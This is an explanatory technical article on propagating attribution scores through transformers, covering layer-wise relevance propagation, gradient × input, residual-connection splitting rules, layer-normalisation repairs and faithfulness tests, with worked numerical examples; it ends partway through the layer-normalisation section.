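# Propagating attribution scores through residual connections, layer normalisation and attention in transformers

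## What is an attribution score, and what must it pass through in a transformer?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) an attribution score, a number for how much that feature contributed. One family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the model's output and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs. The original LRP rules suit plain feed-forward networks, where weighted sums alternate with simple nonlinear functions. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add three operations that those rules handle badly or not at all: residual connections, layer normalisation and attention.

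### Scores and their totals

The attribution score $R_i$ is the contribution of the input $x_i$ to one output $f(x)$ of a model with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. For a classifier, this output is usually a logit, the raw number for one class before the model converts its outputs to probabilities. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the scores for one target output, so the same photograph has different scores for "cat" and "dog". A score is positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

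"Raised" needs a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, put one into the definition: the scores explain the prediction relative to a reference input $x'$, which stands for the absence of the features. They suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding vector for text. (Most papers call the reference input a baseline.) *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) keeps the same definition and asks for a reference to which the model gives a score near zero. Scores are complete if they account for the whole difference:

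$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

When $f(x')$ is close to zero, complete scores simply divide up the output.

The candidate for $R_i$ that takes the least computation is gradient × input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which needs one forward and one backward pass. For a linear model, it is the coefficient times the input value. It can fail badly where the function flattens out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the reference $x'=0$ and the input $x=2$, but the slope at $x=2$ is zero, so the score is zero too. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by $x_i - x'_i$. In this example, the average slope is ½ and $x - x' = 2$, so the score is 1, as completeness requires.

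Completeness does not determine a unique set of scores. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each feature's effect over the orders in which features can switch from their reference values to their actual ones, assigns ½ to each. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

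### LRP on one neuron

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They call the quantity passed backwards "relevance" and constrain it at every layer rather than only in the final scores. This constraint, called conservation, requires total relevance to be the same in each layer, so the relevance scores at the inputs add up to $f(x)$.

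Consider a neuron that computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, with weights $w_{ij}$ and a bias $b_j$, and suppose that relevance $R_j$ has already reached it from above. The basic rule divides $R_j$ in proportion to weight times input:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

If an input feeds several neurons, its score is the sum of what it receives from each. Let $z = 3x_1 - x_2 + 1$ with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$. The terms are 6, −1 and 1, so $z=6$. If this neuron is the output, then $R=6$, and the rule assigns 6 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. These sum to 5, and the remaining 1 belongs to the bias. In general, the inputs receive only $R_j(1-b_j/z_j)$ in total. The remainder can be left with the bias or spread over the inputs, and this choice has a large effect in models with many bias-like terms.

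Conservation alone does not make a rule sensible. If we drop the bias, so that $z=5$, and divide $z$ in proportion to absolute values, $x_1$ gets about 4.29 and $x_2$ gets about 0.71. These scores add up to $z$, but $x_2$ seems to have increased the output, when it actually reduced it. Bach and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to show that conservation does not determine the decomposition.

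The proportional rule is unstable when $z_j$ is close to zero, because it divides by $z_j$. If the bias in the example is changed to −4.9, then $z=0.1$, and a sigmoid maps this to 0.525. LRP passes relevance through such an element-wise function unchanged. Dividing 0.525 in proportion to the contributions to $z$ gives 31.5 to $x_1$, −5.25 to $x_2$ and about −25.7 to the bias. These scores have the correct sum but are useless as an explanation. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabiliser $\varepsilon$, with the sign of $z_j$, to the denominator, which turns the rule into ε-LRP. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the scores halve and the stabiliser absorbs the other half of the relevance, so relevance is no longer fully conserved.

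ReLU networks escape this problem. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the network behaves locally as a linear map. If the network has no biases, then

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

an identity that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) gives as a proposition. LRP arrives at the same terms. Suppose that an active neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, $R_j = z_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$, which is certainly true at the output. Then $z_j$ cancels from the proportional rule, and the input receives $x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\partial f/\partial z_j$, with the sum over active neurons. By the chain rule that is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The same step repeats down to the first layer.

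For example, let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $f = 2h_1 + 4h_2$, again at $(2,1)$. Then $h_1=5$, $h_2=0$ and $f=10$. LRP sends all 10 to $h_1$ and divides it between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 6 to −1, which gives 12 and −2. The gradients are 6 and −2, and multiplying them by the inputs also gives 12 and −2. Adding a bias of 1 inside $h_1$ raises the output to 12, but both methods still return 12 and −2, which sum to 10. Without biases, the scores sum to the output. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree, up to the stabiliser, for any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

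Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP because its rules depend on how the layers are written, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. This objection does not apply to a ReLU network under the ε-rule, given the equivalence with gradients. It matters more for transformers, where almost every proposed fix deliberately departs from the gradient.

### Inside a transformer block

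A transformer works on a list of token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$, one for each word piece, image patch or table column. (From here on $x_t$ is a whole vector, not a single number.) A block updates all of them, and a model stacks many blocks. Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, give the standard equations in matrix form; token by token, each attention head first computes a query, a key and a value from every incoming vector $u_t$:

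$$q_t = W_Q u_t,\qquad k_t = W_K u_t,\qquad v_t = W_V u_t.$$

The match between the query of token $t$ and the key of token $s$ determines an attention weight through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_r \exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\,v_s.$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Several heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The block concatenates their outputs and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$ to give $\mathrm{Attn}(u)_t$. An input token can affect this result through the value and output matrices, which carry its content (the value path), and through the weights $a_{ts}$, which it helps to set (the query-key path).

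After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which treats each token separately: $\mathrm{FF}(u) = W_2\,g(W_1u+b_1)+b_2$, with $g$ a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Layer normalisation rescales a token vector using its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, taken over the vector's components:

$$\mathrm{LN}(u)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{u_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i.$$

The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some language models, such as Llama, use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

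Residual connections add the input of each sub-layer to its output. Designs differ in where they put the normalisation. In a pre-norm block, as in GPT-2, it comes before each sub-layer:

$$y_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x))_t,\qquad x_t^{\text{new}} = y_t + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(y_t)).$$

In a post-norm block, as in BERT, it comes after each addition:

$$y_t = \mathrm{LN}(x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(x)_t),\qquad x_t^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{LN}(y_t + \mathrm{FF}(y_t)).$$

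In a post-norm model, attribution scores must pass through every normalisation layer, because every route from input to output crosses all of them. A pre-norm model instead keeps a running sum, the residual stream, that passes from block to block without normalisation.

The linear maps and the feed-forward layer fit the LRP rules above. The rest does not:

- Residual additions can cancel: if $x_t$ and the sub-layer's output have opposite signs and similar size, their sum is small and the proportional shares become enormous.
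- Layer normalisation ignores scale: doubling a token vector leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the gradient along that vector is close to zero and gradient × input passes back almost nothing.
- Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, $a_{ts}$ and $v_s$, and a rule for dividing sums does not settle how to divide a product.

### Early attempts in translation models

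LRP was applied to attention before it was applied to transformers. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used it on a Chinese–English translation system that combined an attention mechanism with recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. One of the paper's examples shows why attention weights are no substitute for attribution scores. The system had left the word for "house" (as in a house of parliament) out of its translation. The attention weights correctly picked out that word as important for the next step, while LRP put more relevance on the end-of-sentence marker, which is consistent with the system stopping too early.

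For sums, Ding and colleagues used the proportional rule. For a product $u_1u_2$, they gave each factor $u_i$ the share $u_i/(u_1+u_2)$. This conserves relevance, but it has little to do with multiplication, and the shares become very large when the factors nearly cancel in the sum. For example, an attention weight of 0.5 and a value component of −0.49 sum to 0.01, so their shares are 50 and −49.

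Voita, Talbot and colleagues applied these rules to the transformer, ignoring activation functions as Ding and colleagues had. They propagated scores only as far as the attention heads of the encoder, the half of a translation model that reads the source sentence, and not to the input words. In each layer, LRP ranked a few heads far above the rest. The results of a separate pruning experiment largely matched this ranking. Removing 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the specialised heads that LRP had ranked highly were the last to be removed. This is decent evidence for a coarse ranking of components, but it does not test scores for individual words.

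Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, did propagate to the words. For softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections they replaced each function $f_j$ of $n$ inputs by a first-order Taylor expansion that uses zero as the reference point, and took as the contribution of input $i$

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}f_j(0) + x_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

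The constant term $f_j(0)$, which no input produced, is thus shared equally. They then kept only the positive contributions and rescaled them to sum to 1. This let them measure how much of a prediction comes from the source sentence and how much from the words already translated, and they found that the source's share falls as the translation grows. It also means that no word can count against a prediction. They dropped negative contributions because heatmaps that included them did not look reasonable, which is a weak justification.

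Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, report that the variants from 2017 and 2020 can become numerically unstable at the softmax and do not conserve relevance in matrix products. The softmax problem resembles the sigmoid example above, because a softmax over $N$ zeros outputs $1/N$ rather than zero, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any input. In matrix products, a rule for linear layers gives all the relevance to whichever factor it treats as the input, so applying it to both factors doubles the total. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, add that the 2020 method restores the total artificially by normalising relevance afterwards, which makes the total correct even if the relevance was divided incorrectly.

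### How to test a score

Researchers have no ground truth for a word's contribution, so they test attribution scores indirectly. The most common approach is perturbation, which means removing features and observing how the output changes. Leave-one-out, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, sets one feature to zero and scores it by the change in output, $f(x)-f(x_{[x_i=0]})$. This is simple to interpret but slow for long inputs, and it misses redundancy between features. For $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both inputs score zero.

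Other tests remove features in groups. Achtibat and colleagues perturb the input twice, once starting with the most relevant features and once with the least relevant, and measure the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the top-ranked tokens, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, and should be low. Sundararajan and colleagues described early on a flaw that all of these tests share. An image with missing pixels may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the output may fall for that reason alone.

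Rankings throw away the size of the scores. Infidelity, due to Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses it. Draw a random perturbation $I$, predict the change in output from the scores $\phi$, and average the squared error:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

A lower value is better. The formula multiplies $\phi$ by the perturbation, so $\phi$ has to be a rate of change, like a gradient. Scores that already include the input, such as those from LRP, need a modified version of the formula in which the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' scores. Yeh and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of score directly.

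The result depends heavily on the choice of perturbations. For example, $f = x_1x_2$, a product like the ones inside attention, equals 6 at $(2,3)$. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing either feature or both reduces the output to zero.

| Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Squared error, one feature removed | Squared error, both removed | Mean over the three removals |
|---|---|---|---|
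| 6 and 6 (gradient × input, leave-one-out) | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| 3 and 3 (integrated gradients) | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Gradient × input is perfect if the test removes one feature at a time, and integrated gradients is perfect if it removes both together. If the test weights all three removals equally, the best scores are 4 and 4, which are not complete because they sum to 8. Yeh and colleagues prove the first two results in general. Leave-one-out is optimal for single-feature removals, and any complete method is optimal for a single jump to the reference input. A low infidelity therefore means little unless we know which perturbation was used.

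The tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there are cases where the two tests rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, each test checks a different claim about the model, and anyone choosing a test should justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

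Another strategy is to use tasks where the correct explanation is known in advance. Arras and colleagues built a set of about 29,000 sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, so the explanation should point to the verb's subject. They explain the difference between the two logits and check, for instance, how often the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens. Gradient × input is exact for bias-free ReLU networks, but on GPT-2 small it ranked the subject in the top two only 26% of the time, slightly below the 28% for random scores. On Llama-3.2-1B it did so 37% of the time, against 24% for random scores.

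Testing attribution scores against known answers can also mislead. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. Correcting this raised one method's mean reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank of the first correct token, averaged over sentences) from about 0.60 to 0.81. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form relies on the subject, but other words in the sentence may indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural.

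Image studies make the same assumption when they use localisation tests, which measure how much of the positive score falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. In Sundararajan and colleagues' photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlights the leaf underneath. A test with a box around the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors, but the network may well have used them.

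## How is a score divided where a residual connection adds two signals?

A residual connection computes $c = a + b$, where $a$ is the signal that skips the block and $b$ is the block's output. Both are vectors, but the addition works component by component, so a single component is enough to study the rule. The addition is a weighted sum whose weights are both 1, and LRP's proportional rule applies to it directly:

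$$R_a = \frac{a}{c}\,R_c,\qquad R_b = \frac{b}{c}\,R_c.$$

With $a=3$, $b=1$ and one unit of relevance, the skip gets 0.75 and the block gets 0.25. The skip's share goes directly to the block's input. The block's share passes back through the block to the same input, although in an attention layer part of it goes to the inputs of other tokens. The relevance reaching each input is then summed, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes for image networks.

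Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in deep learning software, produces the same split. Let $g = \partial f/\partial c$ and suppose that $R_c = c\,g$, as in gradient × input. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so both branches receive the gradient $g$ unchanged. Multiplying $g$ by each branch's value gives $a\,g = (a/c)R_c$ and $b\,g = (b/c)R_c$. This method never divides by $c$, which Arras and colleagues count as an advantage over coding the rule explicitly, because the explicit version requires a stabiliser in the denominator. The stabiliser absorbs the largest share of relevance when the sum is small.

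### When the branches cancel

Suppose the skip signal is 5 and the block's output is −4.9, so their sum is 0.1. Dividing one unit of relevance in proportion to the two signals gives +50 to the skip and −49 to the block. These scores still add up to 1, but each is about fifty times the size of the original unit.

Whether these scores are right depends on what the rest of the network does with $c$. If the output is $f = 10c = 1$, setting the skip signal to zero lowers $f$ to −49, a drop of 50. Setting the block's output to zero raises $f$ to 50, a rise of 49. The scores therefore match the leave-one-out effects of the two branches. The two contributions are large and opposed, so smaller scores would understate both.

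If the output is now a sigmoid of $c$, as in the earlier single-neuron example, the scores become 26.2 and −25.7, but removing the skip lowers the output by only 0.52, and removing the block raises it by only 0.47. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 even when $c$ is zero, and the rule divides that 0.5 between two branches that did not produce it. The proportional split is safe only if $R_c$ shrinks along with $c$, as it does when relevance is activation times gradient.

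Rounding also introduces errors. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 4 and 8 in steps of 1/32. Rounding 4.9 to 4.90625 reduces the sum to about 0.094, so the explicit rule returns 53.3 and −52.3.

The problem can compound with depth. Even mild cancellation, such as adding 3 and −1, doubles the total size of the scores, ignoring signs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with two residual additions each, and 24 doublings multiply the total by about 17 million. This is a worst case, because positive and negative scores can cancel when they meet again at the block's input. If the block computes $b = -0.98a$, a score of 1 splits into +50 for the skip connection and −49 for the block, and the two sum to 1 again at the block's input. But if a bias or stabiliser inside the block absorbs 2% of the −49, the sum is 1.98, nearly double the correct value.

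Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, encountered this instability when they applied LRP to transformers. In their example, two branches have the values $e^k$ and $1-e^k$, which always sum to 1. At $k=10$, the proportional rule splits one unit of relevance into about +22,026 and −22,025. They prove that this rule conserves relevance across addition, but the example shows that the individual scores can still become very large.

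### Erasure in trained models

Trained models contain large opposing contributions, because some components remove what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output of one first-layer attention head in a four-layer language model. The output stayed almost intact through the second layer, but six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90.7% of it (the median over their samples). When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from the value inputs of those six heads, 91% of it survived the third layer's attention step, compared with 12% in a normal run. So most of the removal depends on the later heads reading the first-layer head's output.

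Erasure makes the results of methods that score one component at a time misleading. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the model's final output matrix and ignores every layer in between. In a sentence about a cupboard, it gave the first head a score for favouring "bottom" over "top". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left that score unchanged, so the score did not depend on the sentence. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence covers one head in one small model.

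In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. A negative value means that the layer tends to erase what is already there. The values were positive for a short stretch near the start, then negative for most of the first half of the network. Around the middle they became positive, with later layers mostly strengthening existing features, and the layers' outputs became much smaller relative to the stream. Heavy cancellation is therefore more likely in the first half of this model than near the output. The measure is crude, because a layer that erases one feature and writes a new one shows only the erasure, and single components can cancel even when the vectors as a whole do not.

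### Rules that keep the shares bounded

The simplest way to prevent explosions is to ignore the signs:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c,\qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c.$$

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) introduced this as "ratio-based splitting" for ResNet, an image network built around residual connections. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) adopted the same formula in DynamicLRP, a general implementation of LRP. Other methods ignore the values and weight the two branches equally. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long machinery will last, gives each branch half of the score. It calls this LRP-0, although that name normally refers to the proportional rule without a stabiliser. Attention rollout, which tracks how tokens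 mix going forwards through the network, also weights the skip connection and attention equally.

| Rule | Branches 5 and −4.9 | Branches 5 and 4.9 | Branches 5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 and −49 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Absolute value | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Equal split | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The absolute-value rule cannot distinguish the first case from the second because it discards the sign of a contribution, as did the division in Bach and colleagues' counterexample. Equal splitting has the further problem of giving too large a share of the score to small block outputs, which are common in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

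Losing the sign of a contribution is a serious problem when a later head erases what an earlier one added. Suppose the stream holds $u = 0.1$, an early head adds $w = 4.9$, and a later head reads $w$ and adds $-w$. The stream ends at 0.1, and the output is ten times that value, or 1. Removing the early head would not change the output, because the later head would then have nothing to cancel, so all the credit should go to $u$.

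The proportional rule gets this right. It gives 50 to the skip and −49 to the later head. The 50 then splits into 1 for $u$ and 49 for $w$, and the later head passes its −49 to $w$, so the totals are 1 for $u$ and 0 for $w$. The absolute-value rule sends 0.495 to $w$ along each route, so $w$ ends up with 0.99 and $u$ with 0.01. Although every share is small and positive, this explanation is almost entirely wrong because $w$ should receive 0.

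Chefer and colleagues repair the proportional rule by rescaling each branch's scores afterwards, so that the branch's total is proportional to the absolute value of its old total. For a single component, this reproduces the absolute-value rule. With several components, it can reverse the signs of the scores. If the example gains a second component in which both branches equal 2, and which also carries one unit of relevance, the block's scores are −49 and 0.5. Their total is negative, so the rescaling turns them into 0.99 and −0.01, and a component that supported the output now counts against it. The repair also bounds only the branch totals, so large scores that cancel within a branch can remain.

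Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, avoid small denominators by dividing by the number of inputs to a neuron instead of by their weighted sum. Their scores conserve the total only up to a constant factor, which is harmless in a plain chain of layers. At a ResNet skip connection, however, the method has to divide by a number that may be small, because scores that have crossed different numbers of layers are not on a common scale. The CAFE method for tabular transformers takes another approach and carries positive and negative scores separately.

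Direct comparisons of splitting rules are rare. Otsuki and colleagues ran one on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They added pixels in order of relevance, removed them in the same order, and took the difference between the areas under the two probability curves as the score. Ratio-based splitting scored 0.545, equal splitting 0.517, and sending nothing through unmodified skips 0.510. These gaps are small compared with the effect of a cosmetic step, rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels, which raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. The experiment left out the signed proportional rule, and the method keeps only positive weights in the other layers, so the results provide little evidence about cancellation.

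### DynamicLRP and the computation graph

Most LRP software attaches rules to whole modules, such as an attention layer, and needs new code for each architecture. DynamicLRP attaches them to elementary operations instead. Deep learning libraries already record these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP goes through this graph from output to inputs and processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result.

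The absolute-value rule needs $a$ and $b$ to split relevance at an addition, but the library does not store them because both derivatives are 1 and ordinary gradients can be computed without them. DynamicLRP therefore leaves a placeholder, called a Promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values. It uses these to recompute $a$ and $b$, splits the relevance, and passes the shares through the operations it has already crossed.

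This procedure can deadlock at a residual connection. The search has to read the block's input to recover the skip signal, but under the ordering rule it can't visit that input until relevance has come back through the block, which can't happen until the addition has been split. Lee and Millan Arias avoid the deadlock by letting the search read the stored value early while holding back the relevance until all of it has arrived.

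The method's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, the speech recogniser Whisper, and Mamba, a language model without attention. A node counts as covered if a rule exists for its operation, whether or not the resulting scores are good. On a question-answering task, the highest-scoring token lay inside the model's predicted answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. It lay inside the correct answer 93.7% and 95.1% of the time, respectively.

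On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both had an area of 1.46 between the two perturbation curves, while gradient × input scored about zero. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 against 6.0 iterations per second) but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB). The gradient form of AttnLRP that Arras and colleagues derive keeps the proportional split at additions, and Lee and Millan Arias tuned DynamicLRP's other rules to resemble AttnLRP's. So the choice of addition rule probably mattered little for this test, which ranks image patches and does not check the size of their scores. DynamicLRP also beat an existing LRP library on VGG16, by 1.77 to 1.69, but VGG16 has no residual connections.

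### The sum over all paths

Each residual connection offers two routes back, around the block or through it. A score can therefore reach the input by any combination of skipped and traversed blocks. For two blocks with local derivative matrices $J_1$ and $J_2$, the derivative of the whole stack is

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1,$$

with one term for each path. A stack of $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths. If we count attention and feed-forward layers as separate blocks, GPT-2 small has $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, before we even consider the routes between tokens.

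The backward pass accounts for every path through the residual blocks without listing them. Suppose that the input is 1, the first block outputs twice its input, and the second outputs −0.5 times its input. The stream goes from 1 to 3 and then to 1.5. The four paths contribute 1 (skipping both blocks), 2 (through the first only), −0.5 (through the second only) and −1 (through both), which sum to 1.5. Going backwards, the proportional rule splits the score of 1.5 into 3 for the skip connection and −1.5 for the second block. These shares merge back into 1.5 at the point between the two blocks, and the rule then splits that into 0.5 for the skip connection and 1 for the first block. The pass covers four paths with two splits, and each extra block adds one split while doubling the number of paths.

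*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevance of a path as the output's relevance multiplied by the share passed on at every step, and a neuron's relevance as the sum over all paths through it. The paper proves, in a general form, that a layer-by-layer backward pass computes exactly this sum. To cover skip connections, the proof adds imaginary copies of the skipped neurons to each intermediate layer, so that every path crosses the same number of layers.

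Their theorem requires the shares leaving each neuron to sum to 1. In a small recurrent network that read 100 time steps, only step 80 determined the answer. Normalised shares gave that step the highest score, whereas unnormalised shares made the scores of early steps explode. However, normalisation constrains only the total, so individual shares can still be large, such as 50 and −49.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same merging to send back a vector, similar to a gradient, instead of finished scores. At each addition, the method keeps the incoming vector and adds the block's own term, so it doesn't divide by a sum of activations. The vector can still grow as terms accumulate, and the method limits this growth by giving the routes inside each block weights that sum to 1.

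## Why do scores vanish at layer normalisation, and which rules prevent it?

The rules for residual additions give each block a share of the relevance, on the assumption that the block passes it back to its input. In a pre-norm transformer, layer normalisation is the first step of every block, and gradient × input loses almost all of that share there. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved this in *XAI for Transformers* and proposed the fix that most later methods use in some form.

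### Why the total is zero

Take the core of layer normalisation, without the stabiliser $\epsilon$ and the learned scale and shift. For a token vector $u$ with $n$ components, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes $y_j = (u_j-\mu)/\sigma$. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number $c$ also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $c$, so $c$ cancels:

$$y_j(cu) = y_j(u)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

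The right-hand side does not depend on $c$. If we differentiate both sides with respect to $c$ and then set $c=1$, we get

$$\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial u_i} = 0.$$

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, in the case where scaling the input has no effect. By the chain rule, the same holds for any output $f$ that the rest of the network computes from $y$:

$$\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial u_i} = 0.$$

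So the gradient × input scores of the token vector sum to zero, however large the output is. The learned scale and shift act on $y$ afterwards and do not change this result.

The stabiliser lets a little relevance through. With $\epsilon$ in the divisor, $y_j(cu) = c(u_j-\mu)/\sqrt{c^2\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, and the same differentiation gives

$$\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial u_i} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2+\epsilon}\,y_j.$$

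The total relevance below the layer is therefore $\epsilon/(\sigma^2+\epsilon)$ times the total above it, which is equivalent to the formula that Ali and colleagues prove. Achtibat and colleagues use the example values of a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, with which about one millionth of the relevance remains.

Only the total vanishes, not the individual scores. For the input $(3,2,1)$, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 0.816, and the outputs are 1.225, 0 and −1.225. The slopes of the first output are

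$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\delta_{i1} - \frac{1}{n} - \frac{y_1y_i}{n}\Big),$$

where $\delta_{i1}$ is 1 for $i=1$ and 0 otherwise. The three terms are the direct effect of a coordinate, its effect through the mean and its effect through the divisor. The slopes come to 0.204, −0.408 and 0.204. Multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 0.612, −0.816 and 0.204, which sum to 0 although the output is 1.225.

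The effect on a whole model depends on where the normalisation sits. In the earlier example, the residual addition gives 0.75 of the relevance to the skip and 0.25 to the block. In a pre-norm model, the 0.75 reaches the block's input and the 0.25 drops out of the total. GPT-2 also normalises the residual stream once more before the output matrix, so the total is already zero at the top of the stream. Each block below then subtracts its own share, so the input tokens' scores add up to minus the sum of all the blocks' shares, which has no fixed relation to the logit.

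BERT is a more extreme case because it normalises every token's embedding before the first block. The proof applies to each token vector separately, so the scores of each combined embedding (word, position and segment) sum to zero, and gradient × input can't rank the tokens. Scores for the word embedding alone, or for the vector just after this normalisation, can still be nonzero.

### Three repairs

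Each repair leaves the prediction alone and changes only the way back. The table applies them to the first output of the example.

| | Gradient × input | Frozen divisor | Frozen mean and divisor | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input (3) | 0.612 | 2.449 | 3.674 | 1.225 |
| Second input (2) | −0.816 | −0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Third input (1) | 0.204 | −0.408 | 0 | 0 |
| Left over as a constant | none | none | −2.449 | none |
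| Total | 0 | 1.225 | 1.225 | 1.225 |

Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant but still compute the mean from the inputs. This makes the layer a linear map that subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, so LRP's proportional rule applies to it directly. The first output is $(\tfrac23\cdot 3 - \tfrac13\cdot 2 - \tfrac13\cdot 1)/0.816$, and its three terms are the scores in the table.

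Ali and colleagues implement this in PyTorch, a deep learning library, using the function `detach()`, which makes automatic differentiation treat a value as a constant. They apply it to layer normalisation's divisor and to the attention weights, then run ordinary gradient × input on the result. The simplified gradient is typically a little faster to compute than the original. *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (2023) uses the same two calls to explain predictions of deaths in hospital.

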